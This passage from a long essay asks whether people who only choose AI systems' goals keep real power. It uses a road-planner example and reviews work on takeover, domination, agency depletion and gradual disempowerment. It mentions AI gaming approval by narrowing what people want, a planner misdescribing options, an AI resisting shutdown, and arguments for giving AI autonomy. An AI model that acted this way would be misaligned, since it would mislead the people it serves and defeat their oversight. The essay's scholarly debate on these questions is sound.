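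0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Russell reports that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to stop that person switching it off, and often has an incentive to allow it. He adds that such a robot would avoid changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them. Even if it knew nothing about their preferences, it would tend to give them more options.

The calculation depends on the council making the right decision. If it does so with probability *q*, letting it decide is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4, which is more than 2 only when *q* is above 0.6. A planner that estimated *q* to be below 0.6 would have no reason, within this example, to wait for permission. A machine that was already certain what residents wanted would also gain nothing from waiting.

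Under Russell's proposal, the council no longer has to decide how much weight to give deaths before it has seen any proposed roads. The planner can show the council two possible roads, infer the weight from its choice, and query it about noise when residents complain.

However, the council no longer has a clear moment of decision, because anything people do may count as evidence of what they want. Residents who use a noisy road because they have no alternative might seem to like it. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player had wanted to lose.

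*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal with another version of the selector's job. The reward function would be a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and its inputs would include the system's interactions with its user and its surroundings. The user would continually help to shape the goal, but could not inspect it as the council inspected its formula.

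Russell does not claim that his machines would settle who is in charge. A machine that serves many people still has to weigh their interests against one another. If a person's wishes change between 2022 and 2035, it also has to decide which ones count. Like Critch and Krueger, Russell worries about human enfeeblement. Well-designed machines could stand back so that people stayed vigorous, but he points out that "exertion is tiring". People might prefer machines that helped a little more.

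### Advisers who would give warning

Some defenders of the view mainly argue that an honest machine could warn people who are about to give up control by accident. Suppose every company director has an AI adviser aligned with that director. Before the board hands a division over to an automated system, the directors ask their advisers what will happen to their own power. If the advisers expect them to lose it, the board chooses a different arrangement. Each director already wants to stay in charge, so they don't need to be public-spirited or to coordinate with other companies.

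On this account, people can delegate nearly all daily decisions as long as they still decide who benefits. If one organisation's systems deceived its owners, outsiders with honest advisers could notice and go to court. Defenders of this view worry that some people will use loyal machines to take power from others, but they doubt that powerful people would lose their positions simply because they never asked for advice.

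Critics reply that competition could make the advice useless. They imagine two groups, each with its own AI. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same, but on condition that its people stay in charge. Group A wins because it has fewer constraints, but its people may no longer be running it. Group A's people might have gone ahead despite an accurate warning because they were afraid of losing to Group B.

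The defenders question whether only one group can survive. Much also depends on how far B's condition puts it at a disadvantage. B will be very slow if keeping people in charge means that someone has to read every contract, but it may lose almost nothing if machines only have to spend the profits as people direct. The argument is therefore strongest for a limited kind of control, in which people receive the benefits and can replace the management but have little to do with the work.

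The advisers might also be less useful than the argument requires. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train AI to write software, and weaker ones to train it to foresee a slow loss of political influence. An adviser that did foresee such a loss might have to refuse to help if the remedy looked like an attempt to destabilise the government. Even a perfect warning would help some people more than others, because a director could vote against the plan while a clerk at the same company could only look for another job.

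### Owners, boards and ministers

Ordinary life gives this view some support, because people often direct work they could not do. A health minister may be unable to remove an appendix but still sets health policy, and most of an airline's shareholders can't fly a plane but still own the airline. So being unable to do the work doesn't by itself prevent someone from controlling it.

But ministers and shareholders have help from people who can do the work. A minister who doubts a hospital's figures can send an inspector who trained elsewhere. Shareholders can hire an auditor, compare the airline with its rivals, and replace the managers with others who know the business. Employees sometimes resign in protest or talk to journalists. In each case, someone understands the work well enough to question it and does not depend entirely on the managers under suspicion.

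If people had stopped doing the work entirely, machines would have to provide this help. A council could buy its automated planner from one company and an automated auditor from another. The auditor might check every junction in the city, which no human inspector has time to do. Its checks would be less reassuring if the two companies had trained their systems on the same data by similar methods, since both systems might miss the same fault.

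The comparison can also make today's leaders look freer than they are. Chief executives and prime ministers have to serve the organisations they lead, and they tend to lose their posts if they stop. Critics take this as evidence that institutions already direct the people who appear to run them. One could equally reply that a prime minister still has a great deal of power, so a selector might too. For that to be true, the selector would need powers like those of a prime minister, who can dismiss a minister and appoint another, usually from several candidates.

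### What the view takes for granted

People have to be able to express a goal close to what they want. The economists expect this to be difficult, so they expect it to provide work. Russell's approach makes the requirement easier to meet because people can reveal their wishes gradually, but their behaviour still has to be a reasonable guide to what they care about.

The planner also has to describe the options honestly. In the tunnel example, a council told that the rock is sound should dig only if such reports are right more than 80 percent of the time, because 80 percent of $10 million is the $8 million it could get from the bridge. If the planner reported sound rock every time, a trusting council would always dig and would get $5 million on average, which is $3 million less than it would get without the planner.

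Choosing the goals also keeps people in charge only if they have good judgement. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that judgement is accurate, though they acknowledge that real people have biases. Good judges may also become scarce. In announcing a working paper on the economics of advanced AI, MIT Sloan (2026) warns that companies which automate entry-level work may lose the future experts they need to check AI's output, although AI could also train such experts faster. If good judges did become scarce, the price of their judgement would rise, much as the economists predict. But the price would be high because few people were able to direct the machines, and most people would be no closer to being in charge.

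Finally, the view holds only if people keep the right to choose. The economists assume this right in their models, where a person has formal authority over every decision, even those in which inattention leaves the machine with real authority. Many defenders would add that people will own the machines. Neither the models nor the tunnel example explains why a city would keep asking its council once the planner could predict how the councillors would vote.

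## The view that choosing the goals is not enough to hold power

The council would clearly lose power if the city stopped asking for its decisions. Critics of the selector world think it may lose power even while the city still asks for its decisions, follows them and delivers good roads. Whether that would be bad is a separate question, since people can be glad to lose power, as an heir may be delighted to lose control of the family firm.

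### Power over others and power to do things

People who disagree about whether selectors hold power may have different kinds of power in mind. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes power over someone, the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do, from power to do things, the capacity for a broad range of actions. One person can gain the second kind without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can the patients.

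Bales uses this distinction to show that a simple argument about takeover relies on two different meanings of "power". According to the argument, AI systems will gain power, and one party's gain is another's loss, so people will lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and other resources help with almost any goal, but this concerns power to do things. Only illegitimate power over others has to come at someone's expense.

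A takeover could still disempower people in other ways. Machines might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales thinks the machines would then have to be strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their help or be threatened by them, and that trade might still serve the machines better than force. Machines could also take resources that people need, even if people were neither useful nor threatening. Bales considers this most plausible if the machines' goals are very large in scale and extend far into the future, but he finds the existing arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

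Bales names three forms the loss could take. Domination means being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People can suffer one without the others. For example, he imagines a future in which humanity runs most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and take orders from nobody, yet have no say in most of what happened.

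Bales assumes that the machines do not care about human flourishing, so his conclusions about takeover don't carry over to aligned systems. His three categories are still useful. Incapacitation is the least convincing charge against an aligned road planner, because residents can get to work and visit friends more safely than before.

Whether power counts as domination depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. An aligned planner looks much like this coach. But on a stricter view, which Bales associates with the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control others can amount to domination even if nobody uses it. Players can leave a team, whereas a council that could not dismiss its planner would depend on the planner continuing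 to act in the council's interest.

It is harder to judge whether the selector world disenfranchises humanity. In Bales's sense, humanity is disenfranchised when AI systems play the key role in determining how society develops. Defenders of the selector world would say that whoever writes the goal plays that role, while critics would say that the machine does. In a footnote, Bales points out that people could make a plan and then die out, leaving AI systems to follow it, so that humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. Few would call those people powerful, since they could not react to anything that happened. This suggests that holding power takes more than having one's instructions followed.

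### How much power each job gives

The council's three possible jobs give it different amounts of each kind of power:

| The council's job | Power over the planner | Power to get roads built |
|---|---|---|
| Write the goal | Steers every plan, as far as the formula allows | Very large while the planner works |
| Pick among options | Settles one plan | Covers the plans on the list |
| Approve or reject | Can stop one plan | Covers the single plan on offer |

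The defenders are right that a council that writes the goal may have more of both kinds of power than any earlier council. But its power to build roads depends on the planner. If the planner fails, the council can still describe the junction it wants, but it can build it only if it has engineers.

The planner can also gain power over the council. Suppose it finds a third plan that would save a row of old trees, but leaves that plan out because it underestimates how much the councillors care about trees. The council then votes for plan B, which it would not have chosen if the third plan had been listed. By Bales's definition, the planner's ability to bring about that vote is a kind of power over the council, even though the planner was trying to help.

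Acting also takes more than having a goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a cluster of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this more or less independently. By this list, a person who only chooses a system's goals still has goals and does some of the deciding, but hands the planning over to the system.

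A selector also learns less. In Chai and Railton's account, agents learn by acting and finding that the results differ from what they expected. A councillor who sees only finished roads still learns something, but misses the dozens of small surprises that an engineer meets on the way. This matters even for someone who only wants to choose goals, because people revise their goals as they gain experience. Chai and Railton are explaining agents in general and do not draw this conclusion about selectors.

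### How helpful systems might narrow people's choices

In the example of the trees, the planner did not change people's wishes. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that a system could reduce people's agency by trying to satisfy their wishes. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them.

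Mitelut and colleagues expect that it will often be easier for systems aiming for approval to simplify what people want than to solve their problems, especially hard ones. This resembles the case of the planner that could raise its survey score by persuading residents they never needed a bridge.

People may not notice that they are losing agency, because they can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut and colleagues review research suggesting that people feel they caused an event when the result matches what they predicted. Some of this research suggests that cues people don't consciously notice can create a false feeling of control. If people can't tell that a system is reducing their agency, they won't rate it lower for doing so, and a system that learns from their ratings won't learn to avoid it.

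Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with small computer simulations. In the simplest, a simulated person chooses at random 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward: a guaranteed reward of 1, a 25 percent chance of 4, a 10 percent chance of 10, and a 1 percent chance of 100. A learning system observes these choices and estimates which option is best. Although the options are equally good on average, over ten runs the system favoured the 10 percent chance of 10 about 31 percent of the time and the 1 percent chance of 100 only 18 percent of the time.

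In the next simulation, the value of each option to the person drifts at random, and the person keeps using all four. Then the researchers add an adviser. It recommends the option it thinks the person values most, and its influence makes that option slightly more valuable to them. This effect is only a two-hundredth of the size of the random influences, but by the end of 10,000 choices the person chooses one option almost every time.

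A rough calculation shows how such a small nudge can matter. Suppose each choice pushes an option's value up or down at random by 1. Most of these pushes cancel out, so after 10,000 choices the value has typically moved by about 100, the square root of 10,000. A nudge of 0.005 per choice, always in favour of the same option, adds up to 50 over the same period. After 40,000 choices, the random pushes and the nudges would each move the value by about 200.

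In the simulation, a weak influence that keeps favouring whichever option is currently ahead can crowd out the alternatives, even if the adviser is truthful and starts out knowing exactly what the person values. But the researchers built this influence into the model, so the result is not evidence that real assistants have it, or of how strong it would be. The simulated adviser also narrows people's choices as a side effect, not as a strategy it has learned.

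Mitelut and colleagues make the much stronger claim that systems aligned with human intent will necessarily move towards depleting human agency. They give reasons to expect some movement in that direction, but they assert that it is necessary without showing it. In their simulation, the person also ends up with more reward than they would have without the adviser, at least when judged by their altered values.

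Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the objection that an aligned system would protect people's options because people want to keep them. They answer that this protection must be a separate goal of the first importance. The strength of their answer depends largely on what "aligned" means. In their formula, an intent-aligned system chooses the action it expects a person to rate most highly, given that person's goal. A system aligned with what people want in a fuller sense would also take account of losses that the raters had missed. The argument therefore applies more directly to systems trained on human approval, as today's chatbots partly are, than to the ideal system that defenders of the selector world have in mind.

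### Giving agency its own place in the score

Mitelut and colleagues propose to score agency separately from reward. Each worthwhile goal open to a person gets a value, *f*, which reflects how much the goal would contribute to the person's long-term well-being and how achievable it is. The person's agency is the sum of these values:

*F* = *f*(goal 1) + *f*(goal 2) + …

The system then picks the action with the highest total of expected approval and future agency. If a goal has shrunk, Mitelut and colleagues multiply its remaining value by a factor, ζ, to stop a large gain in another goal from excusing the loss.

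Suppose a resident can drive or cycle to work, and each option is worth 4, for a total of 8. A new road would raise the value of driving to 7 and lower the value of cycling to 2. The plain sum rises to 9, so the road seems to increase the resident's agency. With ζ set at 0.25, the sum is 7 + 0.25 × 2, or 7.5, and the road counts as a loss.

However, the formula adds no penalty when a goal is lost completely, even though Mitelut and colleagues introduced the factor because they were worried about such losses. Suppose another road raises driving to 9 and makes cycling impossible. The value of cycling falls to 0, and multiplying it by ζ still gives 0. The total is 9 for any ζ, so the road counts as a gain. One repair would be to subtract points in proportion to what the person has lost. Subtracting one extra point for every point lost would give 9 − 4 = 5, and the road would again count as a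 loss.

The full proposal adds up these values for everyone an action affects. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation would take a lot of computation and be technically hard. As a practical start, they suggest that AI systems check their actions against basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

For the council, an agency term could simply award points for every engineer in the city who can still design a junction. The finance committee would then at least have a number to debate. But someone would have to decide how many points an engineer is worth, just as the council had to set *w*, because this protection against becoming a mere selector would itself be part of the reward function.

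Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to take over more and more of the evaluation of agency, because the effects will become too complicated for people to follow. People might then keep a wide range of options only because a machine had calculated that they should. In a footnote, they consider truly safe systems that choose people's goals for them, which would leave a selector with nothing to do, and call it "quite feasible" that these would serve people better than systems pursuing goals that people had chosen.

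### A guardian for the human race

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and still leaves people without control of their lives. His argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have autonomy and nothing could compensate them for losing it. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over decisions until it becomes illogical to decide for themselves. The fourth is that society will resist human decisions because its institutions will come to prefer those made by AI.

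Krook has the most evidence for the claim that people are handing over decisions to automated systems. In one study he cites, 23.1 percent of students reported using ChatGPT to draft assignments and homework. Another found that Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Krook then imagines a car that gives safety so much weight that it won't take its passenger to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. But most of his examples involve decisions that people could easily start making themselves again. A student who used ChatGPT for one essay can write the next one alone, at least while the habit is new.

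Krook's evidence that people will lose the necessary skills is weaker. He cites a survey of 319 office and professional workers about their use of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and the work shifted towards checking and combining what the AI produced. Krook concludes that skills such as recall and comprehension waste away, but the survey recorded how much effort people thought they were making and did not test what they could still do without help.

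Krook's claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is more a premise than a conclusion. Krook defends it by recalling that slaveholders in the American South described their slaves as happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered them. This is a good reason to distrust a master's report of a captive's happiness. But the AI Krook describes, unlike the slaveholders, does not exploit people for its own benefit.

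The claim that no reward could make up for lost autonomy also conflicts with Krook's prediction that deciding for oneself will become illogical. If the claim were true, people would always have a good reason to decide for themselves, even if a machine would decide better. Krook's account works only if people act against that reason. He suggests that they may be too lazy, tired or overwhelmed to make their own decisions, which is plausible.

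Krook compares the future to a conservatorship to explain how society might come to resist human decisions. In a conservatorship, a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears continued to perform under a conservatorship that gave her father control over her finances and work. The comparison conveys how it might feel to live with someone else's decisions, but it does not explain how humanity as a whole would come to have a guardian.

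In an ordinary conservatorship, a judge makes the order and can later end it. Krook does not say who would take the judge's place. He refers to "a complex web of institutional powers" and cites other researchers' work on gradual disempowerment, so this part of his argument depends on theirs. The singer in his example was also released, after 13 years.

### Influence and the means of getting it back

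Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider humanity permanently disempowered if it loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain that influence. This could happen even while people remained numerous and prosperous.

Meaningful influence, in their account, requires the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions, and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People don't have to supervise every action or understand every system. Delegating work, depending on machines, or losing control for a limited time does not amount to permanent disempowerment. Even a very long loss of control may not be permanent, so anyone who claims that it is has to explain why people would remain unable to regain control.

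Sienicki and Sienicki designed the test for humanity as a whole, but it can also be applied on a small scale to the council. Suppose the council leaves all road design to the planner, but keeps a team of practising engineers and a contract that it can cancel. It has not lost power under the test, even if it never cancels the contract. But if none of the engineers has designed a junction for twenty years, they may no longer be able to do the job, and the council would then have no real means of recovery.

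Now suppose the council cannot take the work back, because it has no engineers and no other planner is available. It may still have power, because the test concerns influence, and a health minister can have influence over surgery without being able to operate.

The council can shape objectives by setting *w* and challenge a decision by rejecting a plan. It cannot revise the arrangement, because it has no other arrangement to turn to. Sienicki and Sienicki name all three abilities together, so on a literal reading the council no longer has meaningful influence. A defender of the selector world could reply that setting the objectives matters most and is enough. The test does not settle this disagreement, but it does show that the two sides differ over what counts as meaningful.

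Critics would also have to show that the council's loss was permanent. If the planner is aligned, it would presumably train new engineers if the council asked. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented the council from asking or made the training useless. For example, the road system might have become too complicated for anyone to learn to run in a lifetime.

Finally, suppose a mayor can replace the planner at any time, and sets its goals to suit the few hundred households in his own neighbourhood. Traffic is quick and safe there but slow and unsafe elsewhere. If "humanity" keeps its influence whenever any human has it, nobody has been disempowered in the relevant sense. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency by a number from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that this does not show how influence is divided among people. Bales's idea of disenfranchisement gives a similar result,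 since he counts even a dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation.

The answer changes if the test is applied to each group of residents separately. People outside the mayor's neighbourhood can still regain their influence if they can vote him out. If they cannot, they may have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back, even though the machine does exactly what a person tells it to. Testing each group separately seems better, because otherwise "humanity remains in control" would be true of a world that one person controlled.

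### What a 25 percent estimate covers

Some well-known risk estimates combine losing power with dying out. In February, before a 2026 summit of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The mean was higher partly because nine people answered 70 percent or more. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

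These figures do not show how likely the selector world is, because the question did not separate extinction from disempowerment, or a takeover from a gradual loss of influence. It also did not specify that AI had to be the cause.

Sienicki and Sienicki's way of adding up the risk shows how much the question leaves out. They separate permanent losses that involve a catastrophe from those that happen without one, such as gradual disempowerment. Suppose one respondent sees a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe, a 50 percent chance that it would lead to a permanent loss, and a further 5 percent chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe. The total is

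0.4 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.25

Another respondent might put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of a permanent loss without one at 20 percent:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.25

Both would answer 25 percent, though one considers a loss without catastrophe four times as likely as the other does.

The organisers also chose participants who already worked on these risks, so the group was probably more worried than AI experts in general. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking in the field.

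In the same survey, many participants worried about what people might do with AI that obeyed them. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, participants leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The mayor's case is therefore high among their concerns, but the results offer little evidence about a well-meaning council that can no longer manage without its planner.

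Several participants explained what they took "disempowerment" to mean, and their definitions differed. One would not count a future in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Under either definition, a selector world with aligned machines might not count as disempowerment. A third participant put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have even now over what they do with their time.

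## The view that losing power need not make people worse off

Most people today have almost no influence over how civilisation develops, and many of them live well anyway. Perhaps humanity as a whole could lose most of its influence and still live well.

### The aristocracy after the industrial revolution

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argued in January 2025 that losing power need not make people worse off. He was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, in response to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), which warns that people will lose influence as machines outcompete them in almost every role. Barnett replied that groups often lose relative power when economies grow, as the aristocracy did during the industrial revolution. He argued that few people regret that change, partly because industry made most people,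 who were not aristocrats, better off. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse either, he wrote, because total wealth was growing.

In this comparison, humanity is the aristocracy and AI systems are everyone else. Suppose total income is now 100 and people receive all of it. If the economy grows a thousandfold and their share falls to 1 percent, they receive 1,000, ten times as much as before. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objected that the word "disempowerment" does not distinguish a tiny share of world income from a low standard of living.

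The history partly supports him. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) measures the wealth of British hereditary peers by the estates they left when they died. Their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's. It began to decline seriously only with the Second World War. From the 1980s it recovered to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation, though not relative to the rest of the country.

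However, outside forces, above all postwar politics and taxes, seem to have caused the decline, since peers whose families had made their money in business eventually fared much like the old landed families. The House of Lords had been unable to block tax bills since 1911, so the peers had already lost their best defence. A stronger House of Lords might not have kept taxes down for long, but the peers lost their power first and much of their money later. Russian nobles fared worse than British ones. They lost their land in 1917, and many fled or died.

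The comparison is also weak because much of its appeal comes from the gains to ordinary people, and in the AI version machines take the place of those people. If machines have no interests of their own, no new group benefits when people lose influence.

### What people could sell to machines

In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett predicts that AI systems that pursue their own goals will seek legal rights and take jobs instead of overthrowing governments. They could then trade with people, and both sides would gain from specialisation and from working on a larger scale.

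Ian Turner, another forum user, asked what people would have to offer if machines were better at nearly everything. Barnett answered that people could sell or rent out property, including land, businesses and investments, much as retired people live on savings instead of wages. Turner then asked whether machines would manage capital better than people and so end up owning all of it.

An example with invented figures shows how far this objection holds. Suppose people start with 90 units of wealth and earn 3 percent a year, machines start with 10 and earn 5 percent, and both reinvest everything.

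| | People's wealth | Machines' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After 100 years | 1,730 | 1,315 | 57% |
| After 200 years | 33,200 | 172,900 | 16% |

People's share of wealth collapses while their wealth grows more than three hundredfold, so lower returns alone would not make them poor. But the table leaves out prices. If machines needed the same land and energy as people, 33,200 might buy less of both than 90 did at the start. The result also depends on the law continuing to protect people's property when machines own most of the wealth.

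Barnett points out that every individual already depends on legal protection, since the rest of society could easily rob or kill any one of us but the law usually prevents it. Turner doubts that law would restrain a superintelligence, and asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have passed a law to keep people out of their habitat. People are in a better position than those animals because they already have courts and would be writing laws before the machines became so powerful. But the neighbours who uphold the laws that protect a person today need those laws themselves, and a much stronger machine might not.

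Aligned machines would make much of this dispute unnecessary. They would serve people without payment, and would respect property if people wanted them to. People whose only remaining job was to choose the machines' goals could therefore be very comfortable.

### If the machines have interests

Barnett also thinks AI systems themselves could benefit from gaining power. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind in which people keep their lives and rights but lose most of their share of wealth and decision-making. People let children grow up, pursue their own goals and sometimes become powerful, and Barnett sees no good reason to refuse a sufficiently sophisticated machine the same freedom just because it is made of different material.

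Barnett supports this with a thought experiment about parents who have a child genetically engineered to serve them. The law protects the child from abuse but lets the parents have its mind rewritten if it develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks that aligning advanced AI with its owners' wishes is uncomfortably similar.

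Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems came to have moral status, designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, have a similar worry about human-grade AI designed to want to sacrifice itself for its makers. If they are right, people ought to give up some of their power over machines, even those that obey perfectly and without complaint, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will stay in charge of such machines.

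Nobody knows whether any machine has experiences that matter morally. Barnett leans towards the view that having meaningful preferences is enough to matter morally, but developers choose many of a machine's preferences. One commenter on his post remarked that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, Anthropic could ask it to sign them away, and it would. Even if machines do have interests, their gains show at most that the change might be good overall, and people could still be worse off.

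### Consent

A simpler argument, which assumes nothing about machine minds, is that people hand over tasks because the results are better or cheaper. If nobody forced or deceived them, it is hard to see who has wronged them. They may never have wanted to choose more than the goals, just as few people who take a taxi want to choose the route. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, went further. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying that people want to be "the family pet" and to have someone take care of them all the time.

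People can agree to each step without agreeing to the combined result. For example, a council might put its automated planner in charge of junctions one year, bus routes the next and traffic lights the year after. It would have consented to each change, but never to the city losing its ability to run its own roads.

Consent also counts for less when people cannot afford to refuse. A clerk who lets a machine do her job chooses more freely if she has savings than if she faces eviction. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, notes that new technology can make hard-earned skills worthless, and that others may then use people's need to push them into contracts that leave them open to domination. He wants welfare laws to prevent this.

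The hardest case concerns people who are not yet born, because one generation's consent may bind the next. In Barnett's thread in February 2024, the user Emre Kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, so it is worth taking more time to think. He thought a 2 percent better chance of reaching utopia, instead of something mediocre, mattered far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have delayed the industrial revolution. Another user answered that caution might have been right even then, if people could have learned something useful from the delay.

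Every generation makes choices for the next, and the important question is how much the next can undo. Emigrants may not ask their children where they want to grow up, but the children can at least move back as adults. Barnett himself describes how a machine might make such choices harder to undo. An AI system aligned with a billionaire might keep pursuing what it took to be his wishes after his death, and resist attempts to shut it down. A planner built that way might keep applying the weight on deaths that a council chose in 2026, even if the councillors of 2060 wanted to change it.

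### The kind master

Pettit argues that someone can dominate others without using their power over them, which challenges the idea that good treatment is enough. In the Roman tradition he draws on, a slave with a gentle master was still unfree, because the slave could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. Pettit gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for expressing a political opinion but chooses not to, so that the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

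Pettit's concern is domination, which means that one agent could interfere in another's choices more or less at will. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to basic liberties, such as communicating, moving home or making contracts. A planner's power to decide where to put a roundabout probably does not extend to these liberties, but a power to stop a family from leaving town would.

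The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He argues that a superintelligence that cared about people would still have the power to do as it liked with them, so they would be its pets. He considers the reply that people might remain the legislature, with AI as the executive that carries out their decisions. But citizens are free under a government only if they can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence.

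It is less clear that an obedient machine dominates anyone. The city's planner would probably count as an agent in Pettit's sense, since it can pursue a goal by making new plans when something unforeseen happens. It can also interfere with the council's choices, since Pettit counts misdescribing an option as interference, as well as removing one through something like control of the agenda. But the planner dominates the council only if it can interfere at will. If the council can detect and stop the interference, the planner does not dominate it, however clever the planner is.

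If the council cannot stop the planner, what matters is why the planner obeys. A kind master can stop being kind whenever he chooses. Sparrow thinks a machine that never wanted to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. He thinks people would be free only if the machine's design made such a wish impossible. He admits that this stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence. Making the machine's motives permanent would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. The example of the kind master therefore applies to machines whose obedience people cannot enforce, but less neatly than Sparrow suggests, because an aligned machine may have no separate wishes to hold back.

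The argument applies more clearly to the people whom the machine obeys. Pettit writes that a local council would dominate the residents of one district if it had the power to discriminate against them. A planning machine that obeyed the council would make that power much easier to use, because no engineer could refuse to draw the plans. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, holds that only a natural person can make someone an inferior. On his view, a mayor could do so by using a machine, though the machine itself could not.

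Luck agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues that this might be acceptable. He imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A machine that could never act against human interests would let them do it, while a machine that could act against those interests would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is better, but he grants that it isn't better for people by their own interests at the time. The example therefore justifies a loss to people and doesn't show that they lose nothing.

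Luck's comparison with parents, who dominate their children and arguably should, is more relevant. He uses it to argue only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. Children usually outgrow this domination, however, and Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

### Doing things oneself

People also value making and doing things, even when someone else would do them better. A gardener who could buy better tomatoes may still prefer to grow her own. Barnett (2025) himself gives this reply to the optimists some support in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, where he complains that concern for welfare often treats those it is meant to help as passive recipients of care. He is defending machines, but if good care is not enough for them, it is hard to see why it should be enough for people. Barnett could answer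 that people in his peaceful future would keep their legal freedoms and could garden as much as they liked.

People can go on gardening for enjoyment even if machines do it better, just as they still enjoy chess although computers have long played it better. This is less true of work whose point is that others need it. A surgeon cannot keep operating for her own satisfaction if her patients would be safer with a machine. She could practise on models, but this would be a hobby. People probably vary a great deal in how much they would miss being needed, and plenty would happily give up their jobs if they kept the income.

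### Power as an end and power as protection

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing two claims about why power matters. One is that power is good in itself, so people lose something by giving it up even if all goes well forever. The other is that power is good because it protects people when things go wrong. The peers' veto over taxes was useful to them as protection, though few people today think it was good in itself.

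One way to tell which claim someone holds is to ask whether they would still worry if the machines were guaranteed never to fail or turn on anyone. Someone who would stop worrying cares about protection. Pettit would still object, because he thinks that making interference less likely reduces the worry that someone will interfere, but not the objection to being under their power. He wants people not to live at another's mercy, which does not require them to enjoy power or have any over others.

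The difference affects what the council should do about its engineers. Suppose they cost $1 million a year. The planner has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost the city $100 million, and the engineers could prevent three-quarters of the damage. Their value as protection is then

0.02 × $75 million = $1.5 million a year

and the council should keep them. If the planner improves until the chance is 0.5 percent, their value falls to $375,000, and the finance committee has a good case for letting them go. Someone who thinks a city should be able to run its own roads would add a further sum, which would stay the same however reliable the planner became. At $700,000 a year, it would be enough to save the engineers' jobs.

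If a failure could be permanent, the loss would be far more than $75 million, so the case for protection would also be stronger than it looks from the second figure. And the council may not know how reliable its planner is. The chance of twenty years without a failure would be about 67 percent if the yearly risk were 2 percent and about 90 percent if it were 0.5 percent, so the council could not tell from twenty good years which risk it faced.

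## How much a choice of goals or a veto controls

Besides relying on engineers, the council can protect itself by setting the planner's goal and rejecting its plans. If these two powers give the council enough control, the engineers may not be worth $1 million a year. How much control the powers give depends on what the goal leaves out, who writes the proposals, and whose agreement a decision needs.

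### Points for green blocks

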